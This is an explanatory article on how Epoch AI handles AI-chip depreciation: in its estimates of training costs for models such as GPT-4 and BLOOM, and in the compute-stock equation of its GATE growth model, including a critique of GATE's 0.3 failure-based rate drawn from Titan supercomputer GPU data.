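# How Epoch AI accounts for hardware depreciation in its compute-cost estimates and its GATE model

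## Turning the price of a chip into a cost of computing

Epoch AI is a research nonprofit that collects data on artificial intelligence and estimates, among other things, how much computing AI developers use and what it costs them. According to *Making sense of AI*, it began in 2021 as a group of volunteers compiling data on hundreds of machine-learning models. Much of its work on costs concerns training runs, the long computations that produce a model. The specialized chips for this work cost tens of thousands of dollars each and developers keep them for years, so an analyst has to estimate how much of the price belongs to a single run. The acquisition cost is what the developer paid for the chips, servers and networking. The amortized cost is the part of that price assigned to one use, and it depends on how the analyst spreads the price over the hardware's life.

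Buying hardware can cost far more than using it for one training run. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortized cost of the training run, including energy, was $40 million. Epoch also needs a depreciation assumption in GATE, its 2025 model of AI and economic growth, which tracks a stock of computing capacity that shrinks without new purchases.

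### What depreciation means

Depreciation is the loss of a machine's value or working capacity over time. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics includes wear and tear, rising maintenance, accidental damage and obsolescence in the term. For AI chips, it helps to treat these separately because they happen at different rates.

Physical failure reduces a cluster's capacity. If 50 chips in a cluster of 1,000 fail in a year and nobody replaces them, the cluster loses 5% of its computing power, while the other 950 chips run as fast as before.

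Obsolescence lowers a chip's value even while the chip works as well as before, because newer chips do more computation per dollar. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, cost six times as much as its P100 had in 2016 and performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar. A working P100 therefore competes with hardware that does the same work for about a seventeenth of the purchase price. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that a chip's residual value approaches zero once its electricity and cooling cost more than the market pays for its output, even if the chip still works.

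Depreciation can also mean the schedule in a company's accounts. The IFRS Foundation's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* defines it as the "systematic allocation" of an asset's depreciable amount over its useful life, which is the number of years the owner expects the asset to be worth using. Under straight-line depreciation, the owner charges the same share of the purchase price every year. The standard defines fair value, the price a sale would bring, separately, so a chip's book value is not an estimate of its sale price. However, the owner must record an impairment loss if the book value exceeds what the owner can recover by using or selling the chip.

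A chip's performance, book value and resale price can thus change at different rates. Suppose a company bought a chip three years ago and is writing it off over five years. The chip may run exactly as it did when new, have a book value of 40% of its purchase price, and sell for more or less than its book value, depending on what newer chips cost and how scarce they are.

A chip's useful life also depends on what it is used for. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, for Nvidia's V100 and later designs. Chips no longer used for frontier training remain in wide use for other work. For chips in general, Epoch AI considers a useful life of three to six years likely, while Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues for one to three.

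### Ways to price a chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The simplest way to price it is to divide the chip's price by the number of hours in its assumed useful life. A $30,000 chip with a three-year life costs $30,000 ÷ (3 × 8,760 hours), or $1.14 an hour, and the figure is the same in the chip's first month as in its last. This calculation leaves out interest on the money tied up in the chip, the building with its power and cooling equipment, and any profit for the owner. It also counts all 8,760 hours in a year, as if the chip never stopped. If the chip works only 70% of the time, each working hour costs 43% more.

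An analyst can instead charge a job for the value the chip lost while running it. The usual assumption is exponential depreciation, in which the chip loses a constant percentage of its remaining value every year, so early use costs more than late use. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *BEA depreciation rates* gives some support for this assumption, finding that resale prices for most types of asset follow an exponential decline more closely than a straight line. That evidence covers capital goods in general, and AI chips could be an exception.

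Like straight-line depreciation, charging for lost value leaves out interest, buildings and profit. Cottier and colleagues, who use this method, say they ignore data center infrastructure outside the cluster and interest on loans. The omitted interest is large enough to matter. At an illustrative rate of 10% a year, financing $30,000 for 90 days costs about $740. An estimate of training costs also excludes the value a chip loses while it waits for a job, because that loss occurs outside any job.

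The remaining option is to use the price per chip-hour charged by a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing. To stay in business, the provider has to charge enough to cover hardware, electricity, maintenance, the building, interest and the hours when no customer rents the chip, and still make a profit. The rental price therefore usually overstates the cost to a developer that owns its chips. Cottier and colleagues found that training costs estimated from cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from their own method.

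Choosing which rent to use is also a problem, because list prices for hourly, on-demand use are well above what large customers pay. In August 2022, Google Cloud took 55% off the on-demand price of its own AI chip, the TPU v4, for customers who committed to three years. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported a median advertised rate of $3.53 an hour for one week in October, almost 30% above the $2.74 transaction rate for that week.

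Rents also depend on how scarce chips are. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for the H100 rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, an increase of almost 40% that no depreciation curve would predict. Such swings make it risky to estimate a chip's economic life from its early earnings. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate in which an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year and lost more than $4,400 in its fourth, after operating costs, depreciation and the cost of capital. However, the oldest H100s were in their fourth year when those contract rents rose.

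### Converting the units

Epoch states its depreciation rate in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year because it takes the rate from the growth of price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of purchase price buys. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so growth of 0.14 OOM per year multiplies price-performance by 10^0.14, or about 1.38, each year. If new chips offer 1.38 times the speed per dollar after one year, a buyer who cares only about speed per dollar will pay at most 1/1.38, or about 72%, of the original price for last year's chip. The older chip has therefore lost about 28% of its value.

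After t years, a chip with purchase price P is worth

P × 10^(−0.14t) = P × e^(−0.322t)

because 0.14 × ln 10 = 0.322. The 0.322 (0.32 when rounded) is a continuous rate. It gives the speed of the loss at any instant, as a share of the value left at that instant. Over a whole year the remaining value shrinks while the loss goes on, so the year's total is 1 − e^(−0.322), or 28%, and not 32%. The two percentages describe one assumption, and confusing them is an easy mistake when comparing models. The half-life, the time in which the chip loses half its value, is ln 2 ÷ 0.322, about 2.15 years. After five years a fifth of the price is left.

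### A $30,000 chip for 90 days

Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 for an H100 bought in 2023. Suppose a developer runs one continuously for 90 days. With straight-line depreciation over three years, the cost is $30,000 × 90 ÷ (3 × 365), or about $2,470. Over five years, it is about $1,480. With exponential depreciation at 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, a new chip loses 1 − e^(−0.322 × 90/365), or 7.6%, of its value, which is about $2,290.

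The three figures move apart if the same 90 days come later in the chip's life.

| Age of the chip at the start | Three-year straight line | Five-year straight line | Exponential, 0.14 OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | $2,470 | $1,480 | $2,290 |
| 1 year | $2,470 | $1,480 | $1,660 |
| 2 years | $2,470 | $1,480 | $1,200 |
| 3 years | $0 | $1,480 | $870 |
| 4 years | $0 | $1,480 | $630 |

For a new chip, the exponential charge is close to the three-year straight-line charge, because losing value at a continuous rate of 0.322 per year is initially the same as writing off the price over 1 ÷ 0.322, or 3.1, years. The exponential charge then falls, and it is below the five-year straight-line charge for a job that starts when the chip is more than about 16 months old. Whether Epoch's rate counts as fast or slow depreciation therefore depends on the age of the chips when the job starts. The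 zeros in the table reflect a weakness of straight-line depreciation, since a chip can still do paid work after its depreciation schedule ends.

Renting for 90 days at the March 2026 contract rate of $2.35 an hour would cost about $5,080, more than twice the exponential figure. Profit and scarcity explain at most part of that gap, because the rent also covers electricity, the network and the rest of the server, while the $30,000 buys only the chip. Under the markups that Cottier and colleagues apply, the network and the rest of the server roughly double the hardware cost.

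### Epoch's earlier method

Epoch's previous study of dollar training costs divided by a fixed life. In Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), the researcher Ben Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022. The basic formula was

hardware cost = (training time ÷ hardware replacement time) × number of chips × price per chip

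and Cottier set the replacement time at two years for every system. The figure came from Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. Cottier gave it a 90% interval of one to four years. Replacing chips after less than a year of continuous use seemed unreasonable, given that Nvidia brought out a new data center chip only about every two years and that swapping hardware has costs of its own. Keeping them beyond four seemed unreasonable too, judging by how soon developers had moved to better ones.

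Training times and chip counts were often unknown, so Cottier usually divided the number of arithmetic operations in the training run by the number a dollar buys over two years, assuming chips achieved 35% of their peak speed. Under either method, cost is inversely proportional to the replacement time, so a one-year life doubles every cost in the dataset and a four-year life halves it. The growth rate stays the same because the same factor applies to every system, so Cottier had more confidence in that rate (0.49 orders of magnitude per year, about a tripling) than in any single dollar figure.

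A V100 priced at about $9,030 costs $0.52 an hour over two years of continuous use. The cloud company Lambda was charging $1.50 an hour for one. Cottier estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost $1.1 million, while an estimate based on Lambda's price was $4.6 million. The difference in hourly price accounts for most of that gap, a factor of 2.9, and different assumptions about the share of peak speed account for another factor of 1.4.

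Cottier knew that a flat charge ignores the falling price of older chips, and tried to estimate the error. If the prices of existing chips followed the price-performance trend, which at the time meant halving every 2.5 years, a two-year-old model would sell for 43% less than at release. Reported prices of six Nvidia data center chips had fallen by only about 7% on average over their first two years, and the V100's had risen by 20%. A chip shortage around 2020 explains some of this, and list prices for new units are not resale prices. The prices still suggest that old chips can hold their value better than the trend implies. Cottier used the average of the two figures, 25%, as the likely overestimate, and suggested that future work use a curve on which hardware costs more soon after release than near the end of its life.

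In their 2024 study, Cottier and colleagues dropped the two-year life and instead charged each training run for the value its chips lost during the run. They assumed that value fell by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year from the date the hardware became available. They also added servers, networking and energy, which the 2023 estimates had left out. For the $30,000 chip, the change in depreciation alone lowers the cost of 90 days from $3,700 to $2,290 if the chip is new, and to $1,660 if it is a year old.

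## How Epoch AI estimates the hardware cost of a training run

The February 2025 revision of the study covers 41 models, each among the ten with the most training compute when it came out. For each model, Cottier and colleagues estimate what the hardware cost to buy, how much of that value remained when training began, and how much value the hardware lost during training. They then add the cost of electricity. The method sets no fixed lifetime for hardware, so even an old chip keeps some value and adds to the estimated cost of a training run.

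### From the purchase price to the value at the start of training

The acquisition cost per chip includes a share of the cost of the server and of the network between servers. Developers rarely disclose what they paid, so Cottier and colleagues use the earliest price they can find for each GPU (graphics processing unit, the type of chip Nvidia sells). When they have the price of a whole server, they divide it by the number of chips inside. When they have only the price of a chip, they multiply it by a factor that covers the rest of the server. They calculated this factor from three Nvidia chips whose prices are known both alone and in an eight-chip DGX server, and got 1.54 for the P100, 1.69 for the V100 and 1.66 for the A100. For other Nvidia chips and for Google's TPUs, they use the mean, 1.64.

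Epoch AI then multiplies by 1.23 to cover networking, which it estimates at 19% of a cluster's cost (1 ÷ 0.81 is 1.23). The server and networking factors are rough. Large clusters tend to use a different Nvidia server, the HGX, but the team found very little information on its price. Google does not sell its TPUs, so the team estimates that one costs Google about $5,000, midway between a manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU.

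The next step reduces the acquisition cost to the hardware's value on the day training began:

start value per chip = acquisition cost per chip ÷ e^(r × ln 10 × age)

Here r is the depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, and age is the number of years from the date the hardware became available to the start of training. For GPUs, the availability date is 90 days after the chip went on the market, to allow for shipping. For TPUs, it is the day Google announced the chip. The team knows when training took place for only a few models. For the rest, it estimates the start of training by counting back from the publication date, subtracting 60 days for evaluation and writing and then the length of the training run. If the length is unreported, the team uses the median of about 33 days.

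The value of r comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which estimated that price-performance across 33 machine-learning chips had grown by 0.14 orders of magnitude per year, with a 90% interval of 0.10 to 0.18. Cottier and colleagues apply this rate to the whole acquisition cost, although the chip accounts for only about half of it. They therefore assume that servers and network equipment lose value as fast as GPUs.

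The estimate also uses each chip's speed at 32-bit precision, which stores each number in 32 bits. Chipmakers have since added circuits that work much faster on shorter numbers, and developers of large models train mostly with those. Cottier and colleagues note that such one-time gains would make the rate faster. The chip specifications and prices in their appendix imply that price-performance at 16-bit precision grew by about 0.20 orders of magnitude per year between the P100 in 2016 and the A100 in 2020. Most of that gain came with the V100, the first Nvidia chip with the new circuits, and the rate from the V100 to the A100 was only 0.13. Newer Epoch estimates of overall price-performance growth, 35% and 49% a year, correspond to 0.13 and 0.17, both within the original interval.

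### The value lost during training

With exponential depreciation, the exact charge for a training run that lasts T years is

amortized cost = start value per chip × number of chips × (1 − e^(−r × ln 10 × T))

This formula requires both the number of chips and the length of the run, and developers often publish neither. Their product, the number of chip-hours, is easier to find. An analyst can also calculate it by dividing the total number of operations in the training run by the number a chip performs per hour in practice. Cottier and colleagues therefore use a linear approximation:

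amortized cost ≈ start value per chip × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

The approximation assumes that the hardware loses value at its first-day rate throughout the run, which slightly overstates the cost. For a 33-day run, the error is under 2%, far less than the uncertainty in the other inputs.

The approximation needs little information. For example, the BigScience research collaboration trained BLOOM, an open language model, in 2022 using 1.16 million A100-hours, or about 133 chip-years. An A100 with its share of the server and network cost about $30,700, and chips about a year and a half old have 62% of their value left. Multiplying 133 by $30,700, 0.62 and 0.322 gives about $0.8 million, which matches the published estimate.

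### The GPT-4 estimate

OpenAI has not published what hardware it used to train GPT-4 or how long the training took. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data, analyzed by SemiAnalysis, suggesting that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. Epoch AI lists 95 days in its table of training times. At $30,700 per chip, 25,000 chips cost about $770 million, close to Cottier and colleagues' rounded figure of $800 million.

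The A100 came out in May 2020, so under the 90-day rule it became available in August 2020. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, so a 95-day run must have started around May. The chips were then about 1.75 years old by the study's count, and the hardware had kept 57% of its value, or $455 million. Over 95 days, the linear formula takes off another 8.4%, or $38 million, while the exact formula gives $37 million. Electricity adds roughly $3 million, assuming 0.8 kilowatts of rated power per chip including the server, 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the study's figures for average power use and cooling. The published total is $40 million.

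Straight-line depreciation on the same $800 million gives a charge of $69 million with a three-year lifetime, $42 million with a five-year lifetime, and $104 million with Cottier's earlier two-year replacement time. The exponential charge is close to the five-year figure only because the chips were not new. For new chips, the same formula would have given $67 million, close to the three-year figure.

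Under the formula, the hardware had lost $345 million in value by the time GPT-4's training began, about nine times the amount charged to the training run. That loss counts toward whatever projects used the chips earlier, or toward no project if the chips were idle or not yet built.

### Why the depreciation rate has a small effect

Cottier and colleagues recalculated their costs with r set to 0.10 and 0.18, the ends of the 90% interval. They also tried 0.30, an extreme case based on Nvidia's claim that the speed of a single GPU at running AI models had risen a thousandfold in ten years. The last column of this table gives their average results. The other columns apply the linear formula to GPT-4's $800 million of hardware.

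| r (OOM per year) | Value at start of training | Share lost in 95 days | Charge to GPT-4 | Average change in cost across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $535 million | 6.0% | $32 million | −15% |
| 0.14 | $455 million | 8.4% | $38 million | baseline |
| 0.18 | $387 million | 10.8% | $42 million | +10% |
| 0.30 | $239 million | 18.0% | $43 million | +30% |

Raising the depreciation rate r from 0.14 to 0.30 increases the hardware cost charged to GPT-4 by only 12%. At a higher rate, the hardware loses a larger share of its value during training, but it is also worth less when training starts, and the two effects partly cancel. If a developer used the hardware continuously from the day it became available, the charges over its whole life would add up to the purchase price whatever the rate, though a higher rate would shift more of them to the early years.

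The linear formula shows how strong this damping is. For a given number of chip-hours and a given purchase price, the cost varies as

r × e^(−r × ln 10 × age)

For a new chip, the exponential term equals one, so the estimated cost is proportional to the depreciation rate r. For an older chip, a 1% increase in r raises the cost by about (1 − r × ln 10 × age)%, which is 0.44% at the 1.75-year chip age used for GPT-4. The effect falls to zero when age equals 1 ÷ (r × ln 10), or 3.1 years at r = 0.14. Beyond that age, faster depreciation lowers the estimated cost. For example, raising r from 0.14 to 0.18 increases the cost of using a new chip by 29% but reduces the cost of using a four-year-old chip by 11%.

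The averages in the last column fit this pattern. If we ignore electricity, the formula gives these averages for chips about 1.4 to 1.9 years old, so most of the models in the study were probably trained on fairly recent hardware.

The damping also limits how high the estimate can go. For hardware that is 1.75 years old, the charge to GPT-4 peaks at about $44 million when r is 0.25 and falls at higher values of r. No value of r produces the $69 million given by three-year straight-line depreciation, so a test that varies only r misses most of the difference between reasonable ways of charging for the same machines. When r is near zero, the hardware is almost free, because chips that never lose value cost their owner only electricity and the omitted expenses.

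The estimated growth rate of training costs is less sensitive to the depreciation rate, r, than the dollar figures are. Cottier and colleagues find that the cost of training frontier models has grown 2.4-fold per year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9, and none of the alternative depreciation rates they tested changed this significantly. Changing r multiplies each model's hardware cost by a factor that depends only on the age of its chips, so the growth rate would change only if developers had come to use steadily older or newer chips, and then only slightly. If the average age had risen by a full year over eight years, raising r to 0.18 would lower the growth rate from 2.40 to about 2.37.

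### Counting age from the chip's release

The formula uses the age of the chip design, which may be much older than the chip itself. Nvidia sells each design for years, so a developer may buy A100s long after the first ones shipped. Under the formula, those chips have already lost much of their value when the developer buys them.

This matters because a late buyer of new A100s saved less than the formula implies. The study's price data list the A100 at $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a drop of 17%, while the formula implies a drop of more than 40% over a similar period. If the owner of GPT-4's hardware had bought all of it at the 2022 price just before training, it would have cost about $670 million, and the 95-day charge would be $56 million, almost 50% more than the study's method gives. There is no public record of when the owner bought the chips, so the true charge could be anywhere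 between the two figures, or outside that range if the owner negotiated a discount.

Gemini Ultra, which Google released in December 2023, is another example. Cottier and colleagues estimate that it cost $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Epoch AI estimates that it took more than twice as much computation. In the first version of the study, they explain that Google avoids Nvidia's markup by making its own chips, and that the chips had depreciated. About two years had passed between the announcement of the TPU v4 and the training run, and the formula removes about half the chips' value in that time. If Google built many of those TPUs well after the announcement, the estimate is too low.

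Cottier and colleagues tested their date assumptions, but only over a narrow range. In one test, they removed the 90-day shipping delay and moved the default start of training 15 days later, which made the chips older and lowered costs by 4% on average. In another, they extended the delay to 180 days and moved the start 60 days earlier, which raised costs by 10%. Neither test changed the growth rate. The second test shifted the dates by a total of five months, but a developer can easily buy a chip a year or two after its release.

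### Comparisons with other cost figures

Cottier and colleagues checked their estimates against cloud rental prices, a method that does not require a depreciation rate. For each model, they looked for the price that the developer's most likely cloud provider charged for the same chip at around the same time. They used the rate for a three-year commitment because quotes they had requested suggested that customers often pay well below the list price. Costs estimated this way grew at a similar rate but were about twice as high on average. This difference does not show that the depreciation rate of 0.14 is too low, because rental prices cover much more than the hardware. Epoch AI has since used rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour to estimate what OpenAI spends on training. It still amortizes hardware in its general cost data, where the most expensive model is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at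 $500 million.

Direct comparisons with developers' own figures are scarce, and the study includes only two. The BLOOM project had a budget of about $3 million including experiments, and the final training run used 37% of the project's energy. If cost was proportional to energy use, the run cost about $1.2 million. Amortization gives an estimate of $0.8 million, and cloud prices give $2.0 million. For OPT-175B, Meta's 2022 replication of GPT-3, the training log gives a cost of $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours, or $1.98 million. Amortization gives $0.7 million, 65% below the logged cost, and cloud prices give $1.5 million.

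The amortized estimate is thus too low in both cases, though neither case tests depreciation alone. BLOOM's developers describe their total as the equivalent of $2 million to $5 million in cloud computing, so it probably includes costs that the study deliberately excludes. Three-year straight-line depreciation would put BLOOM at about $1.4 million, which is closer to the $1.2 million than the study's own figure is, but one model is too little evidence to prefer that method.

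For models trained on GPUs, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate. For GPT-4, the interval is $12 million to $160 million. They obtained it by recalculating the cost many times, each time drawing every input at random from a plausible range. The largest sources of uncertainty were the number of chip-hours, which may be off by a factor of three, and the price of the chip, which may be off by a factor of two. For models trained on TPUs, the interval is 0.2 to 5 times the central estimate.

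Even this may be too narrow for GPT-4. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, uses GPT-4 as an example of a "Speculative" entry because the duration and hardware come from secondhand reports. Entries with that label may be off by a factor of about 31 in either direction. A 10% or 15% change caused by the depreciation rate is minor by comparison. But errors in chip-hours differ from model to model and partly average out, while a poor depreciation method biases most of the estimates in the same direction.

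### Costs outside the estimate

The study omits some costs that are large compared with the $38 million it charges for GPT-4's hardware. At an illustrative interest rate of 10% a year, tying up $455 million for 95 days costs about $12 million. Leaving the cluster idle for a month before training would cost another $12 million in lost value. The study also leaves out the data center building, maintenance, and the staff who run the site.

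The $40 million covers only the final training run. Developers also use the hardware for experiments, failed attempts and smaller test models. Cottier and colleagues estimate that total computation is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. Including this work, under the same depreciation assumption, raises the amortized hardware cost of GPT-4 to $90 million.

Cottier and colleagues also ignore hardware failure, citing data from BLOOM, whose training cluster of 384 A100s had one to two failures a week. They calculate that even if each failure had destroyed a chip, the expected lifetime of a chip would have been 3.7 years. They expect the actual loss to be much smaller, because Nvidia's warranty covers defects and Nvidia repairs or replaces faulty chips in far less than 3.7 years.

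The calculation alone is weak support for ignoring hardware failure, since 3.7 years is not a long life for a chip. It corresponds to two failures a week, or 27% of the cluster in a year, close to the 28% that the study assumes for obsolescence. At one failure a week, 14% of the cluster would fail in a year. Ignoring failure is therefore reasonable only if most faults are repairable or covered by warranty. Warranties don't apply to Google's TPUs, which the company has to replace at its own expense.

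## Depreciation in the GATE model of AI and growth

GATE's depreciation rate is based on hardware failure, which Cottier and colleagues ignore. GATE, short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, simulates the world economy from 2025 onward. An imaginary planner divides world output among consumption, AI chips, research on better hardware and software, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery, to maximize households' well-being over time. Using more compute to train AI systems increases the share of tasks they can do, and using more to run them increases the number of "digital workers" on those tasks. The extra output helps pay for more chips.

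### How the compute stock grows and shrinks

*GATE* (2025), the paper describing the model, gives this rule for the compute stock:

dQ/dt = I_q × H − δ_Q × Q

Q is the number of operations per year that all installed hardware can perform. I_q is spending on new hardware, not counting the extra cost of expanding quickly. H is the yearly computing capacity that one dollar of new hardware buys. It starts at about 10^18 operations per year per dollar, roughly what an H100 provides at a price of $40,000. The compute depreciation rate, δ_Q, is 0.3 per year, compared with 0.065 for ordinary capital.

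Since 0.3 is a continuous rate, the stock shrinks by 26% in a year without purchases. It would halve in 2.3 years, while ordinary capital would take almost 11. The rate is the same for hardware of every age.

Hardware progress raises H, which improves only the chips the planner buys afterwards, while software progress makes every installed chip more useful. Epoch AI sets the initial growth rate of software efficiency at 70% a year, so the "effective compute" of existing chips, which counts software gains, would at first grow by a net 40% a year even if the planner bought nothing.

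GATE adds up all the effective compute that has gone into the largest training run, and this total has no depreciation term. If a chip fails after a year of training, its contribution remains in the total. This makes early investment more attractive than a 30% depreciation rate might suggest.

### Where the 30% comes from

The paper's main text attributes the depreciation rate to both physical degradation and obsolescence, but the appendix calculates it from failures alone. The appendix cites a study of the 18,688 GPUs in Titan, a supercomputer that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019, and reports that they lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. Epoch AI takes the inverse of that lifetime as the failure rate and gives it as approximately 0.3 per year. The inverse of 2.8 is 0.36, and a rate of 0.3 would correspond to an average life of 3.3 years.

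Epoch AI's current documentation for the model attributes depreciation to failures and does not mention obsolescence. But it still defines δ_Q as the rate at which compute "loses value", and illustrates this with a share of the stock disappearing each year. The equation fits only a loss of stock, not a loss of value, because Q counts operations rather than dollars.

The Titan study is Ostrouchov and colleagues' *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (2020). It covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU operation and uses time between failures and survival analysis, which accounts for units still working when observation ends. Its main finding is that reliability depended heavily on how well the cooling system removed heat. The study supports reading δ_Q as a failure rate because it measured failures, not how fast better chips made Titan's GPUs obsolete.

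### How often Titan's GPUs failed

The Titan data also give reason to doubt that 30% of the GPUs failed each year. In *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023), Min, Hong, Ostrouchov and colleagues reanalyzed the records of 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016. They counted a GPU as failed if it had a memory error that the hardware could not correct or if it lost its connection to the rest of the computer. Of these GPUs, 4,220 failed and 15,099 (78%) had not failed when observation of them ended.

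At 0.3 failures per GPU per year, 100,000 GPU-years would produce about 30,000 failures. The 4,220 recorded failures amount to a rate of about 4% a year. The true rate for the older GPUs was somewhat higher, because the 100,000 GPU-years include time that newer GPUs spent in service, and few of those failed. If the older GPUs accounted for 70% of the GPU-years, their rate would be 6%.

These figures may still understate GPU failures, because Oak Ridge removed many GPUs before they failed. *GPU Age-Aware Scheduling to Improve the Reliability of Leadership Jobs on Titan* (Zimmer, Maxwell et al., 2018) reports that the laboratory had replaced about 9,500 by July 2017, choosing those most likely to fail according to Nvidia's model. We can allow for this by counting every replacement as a failure. Titan used more than 30,000 GPUs in 18,688 positions over its lifetime, so it needed at least 11,300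 replacements, or roughly 11% a year.

Failures were also concentrated in time. According to Zimmer and colleagues, Titan initially had about one GPU-related failure a week, equivalent to 0.3% of its GPUs a year. Failures began to rise in mid-2015 and peaked at an average of 12 nodes a day, each with one GPU. A full year at that rate would have affected only 23% of the machine. After the replacements, the team put the failure rate at five a day among 9,188 old GPUs and one a day among 9,500 new ones, or about 20% and 4% a year.

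The cause was a manufacturing fault on the card that held the chip, and heat made it worse. *SSH-Net* (2026), which tests a neural network for predicting failures on the same records, also finds the highest risk in the top section of each cabinet and attributes this to Titan's cooling system. A fault in one product, the Nvidia K20X, is a weak basis for estimating the failure rate of all AI hardware over the coming decades.

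It is unclear how a 2.8-year average fits with these counts. It may be the average age at failure of only the GPUs that failed, in which case its inverse is not a failure rate. Suppose that 10 chips out of 1,000 fail at an average age of 2.8 years and the other 990 run for six years without failing. The inverse of 2.8 years is about 36% a year, but the actual failure rate is under 0.2% a year.

Epoch AI also writes that the replacement GPUs installed in 2017 often lasted more than three years. They could not have lasted that long in Titan, because Oak Ridge shut it down in the summer of 2019.

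### Why adding obsolescence would count it twice

GATE already includes obsolescence through hardware efficiency, H, which initially grows by 27.5% a year, so obsolescence can't also justify using 0.3 when the failure rate is lower. For example, a dollar of hardware that performs 10^18 operations a year will still have that capacity a year later if none of it fails, but by then new hardware with the same capacity will cost only 76 cents. The owner will have lost 24 cents to obsolescence without any loss of computing capacity in the economy.

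In GATE, the market value of a given set of chips falls at a continuous rate of δ_Q plus the growth rate of H, initially 0.3 + 0.275 = 0.575 per year. Raising δ_Q to reflect obsolescence would count it twice, because the owner would lose value through the falling price and again through the removal of computing capacity from chips that still work.

Obsolescence reduces the compute stock only when an owner switches off a chip because its output no longer covers the cost of electricity and space. A depreciation rate could legitimately include such retirements. But GATE's rule for the compute stock includes no running costs that would make a working chip unprofitable, and Epoch AI used no data on retirements to derive the 0.3 figure.

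The 0.3 in GATE is close to the continuous rate of 0.32 that Cottier and colleagues use, but this is a coincidence. Their rate covers only obsolescence, so it corresponds to the 27.5% growth in hardware efficiency in GATE. Epoch AI describes that growth rate as broadly consistent with its 2023 research on price-performance, from which Cottier and colleagues also took their rate.

| | Cottier and colleagues | GATE, initial rates |
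|---|---|---|
| Failure, per year | ignored | 0.30 |
| Obsolescence, per year | 0.32 | 0.275 |
| Total loss of value, per year | 0.32 | 0.575 |
| Value left after one year | 72% | 56% |
| Value left after three years | 38% | 18% |

Hardware thus loses value much faster in GATE, even though the two headline rates are almost the same. The gap could widen during a simulation, because spending more on hardware research makes H grow faster. With GATE's default settings, a tenfold increase in research spending initially raises the growth rate of H by 38%, to about 0.38 per year.

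### What the rate does to the cost of compute

The following calculations, which are not Epoch AI's own, apply GATE's equations and default values to simplified cases. They compare a δ_Q of 0.3 with a δ_Q of 0.1, which is close to Titan's overall replacement rate.

Ignoring adjustment costs, the yearly cost of holding a dollar of compute has three parts: interest on the money, the hardware that fails, and the fall in the price of what remains. At 5% interest, the total is 5 + 30 + 27.5 = 62.5 cents. With a δ_Q of 0.1, it is 42.5 cents, or 32% less. Interest would probably be higher in a booming economy, which would make depreciation a smaller part of the total. If consumption per person grew by 10% a year, GATE's assumptions about how households value future consumption would imply an interest rate of almost 20%, and the lower δ_Q would then reduce the total by 26%.

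Adjustment costs make the effect of depreciation larger. GATE's formula for the total investment needed, I_Q, is

I_Q = Q ÷ (χ × a_Q × H) × [(1 + a_Q × I_q × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

where χ controls how steeply costs rise with the speed of expansion and a_Q is the timescale, in years, over which the supply chain can expand without large extra costs. Epoch AI sets χ at 4 and a_Q at 2, citing the difficulty of expanding chip production and a study that found new chip factories take 1.6 to 2.2 years to start producing.

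To grow the hardware stock at a given net rate, the planner also has to replace the hardware that fails. Let x be the net growth rate plus δ_Q. The investment needed each year is then [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1] ÷ 8 times the cost of buying the existing stock new at current prices.

| Net growth rate of the compute stock, per year | Investment if δ_Q = 0.3 | Investment if δ_Q = 0.1 | Reduction | Reduction without adjustment costs |
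|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 81% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 50% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 20.9 | 13.0 | 38% | 15% |

At a net growth rate of 1.0, the stock grows 2.7-fold in a year and depreciation accounts for less than a quarter of purchases. Lowering δ_Q to 0.1 still cuts the required investment by 38%, because replacements add to purchases whose marginal cost is already very high.

The formula questionably applies adjustment costs to all purchases, including replacements. With a δ_Q of 0.3, a planner who keeps the stock constant by replacing only failed hardware pays 2.3 times the normal price every year. In reality, chipmakers facing steady demand for replacements would not need to keep expanding their factories. GATE therefore probably overstates the effect of depreciation when the compute stock grows slowly.

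These calculations also hold growth fixed, whereas GATE's planner chooses it. If compute lasts longer, the planner can spend less to reach the same capacity, but also has a reason to build more. The calculations therefore cannot show whether total investment would rise or fall in a full simulation.

### The ten-year life in the hardware ceiling

GATE also assumes a 10-year hardware life when it sets a ceiling on H, which conflicts with the depreciation rate of 0.3. Epoch AI includes the ceiling because the current type of chip cannot become more efficient indefinitely. It starts from an estimate of the most operations such chips could ever perform per joule and assumes that electricity falls to 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. This gives about 10^24 operations per dollar over the hardware's life, which Epoch AI divides by 10 years to get a ceiling of 10^23 operations per year per dollar.

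If hardware disappeared at a rate of 0.3 a year, only 5% would be working after 10 years. Replacing the 10 years with 3.3 years, the average life that matches a rate of 0.3, raises the ceiling threefold, to 3 × 10^23. A shorter life raises the ceiling because the calculation holds total operations per dollar fixed and spreads them over fewer years.

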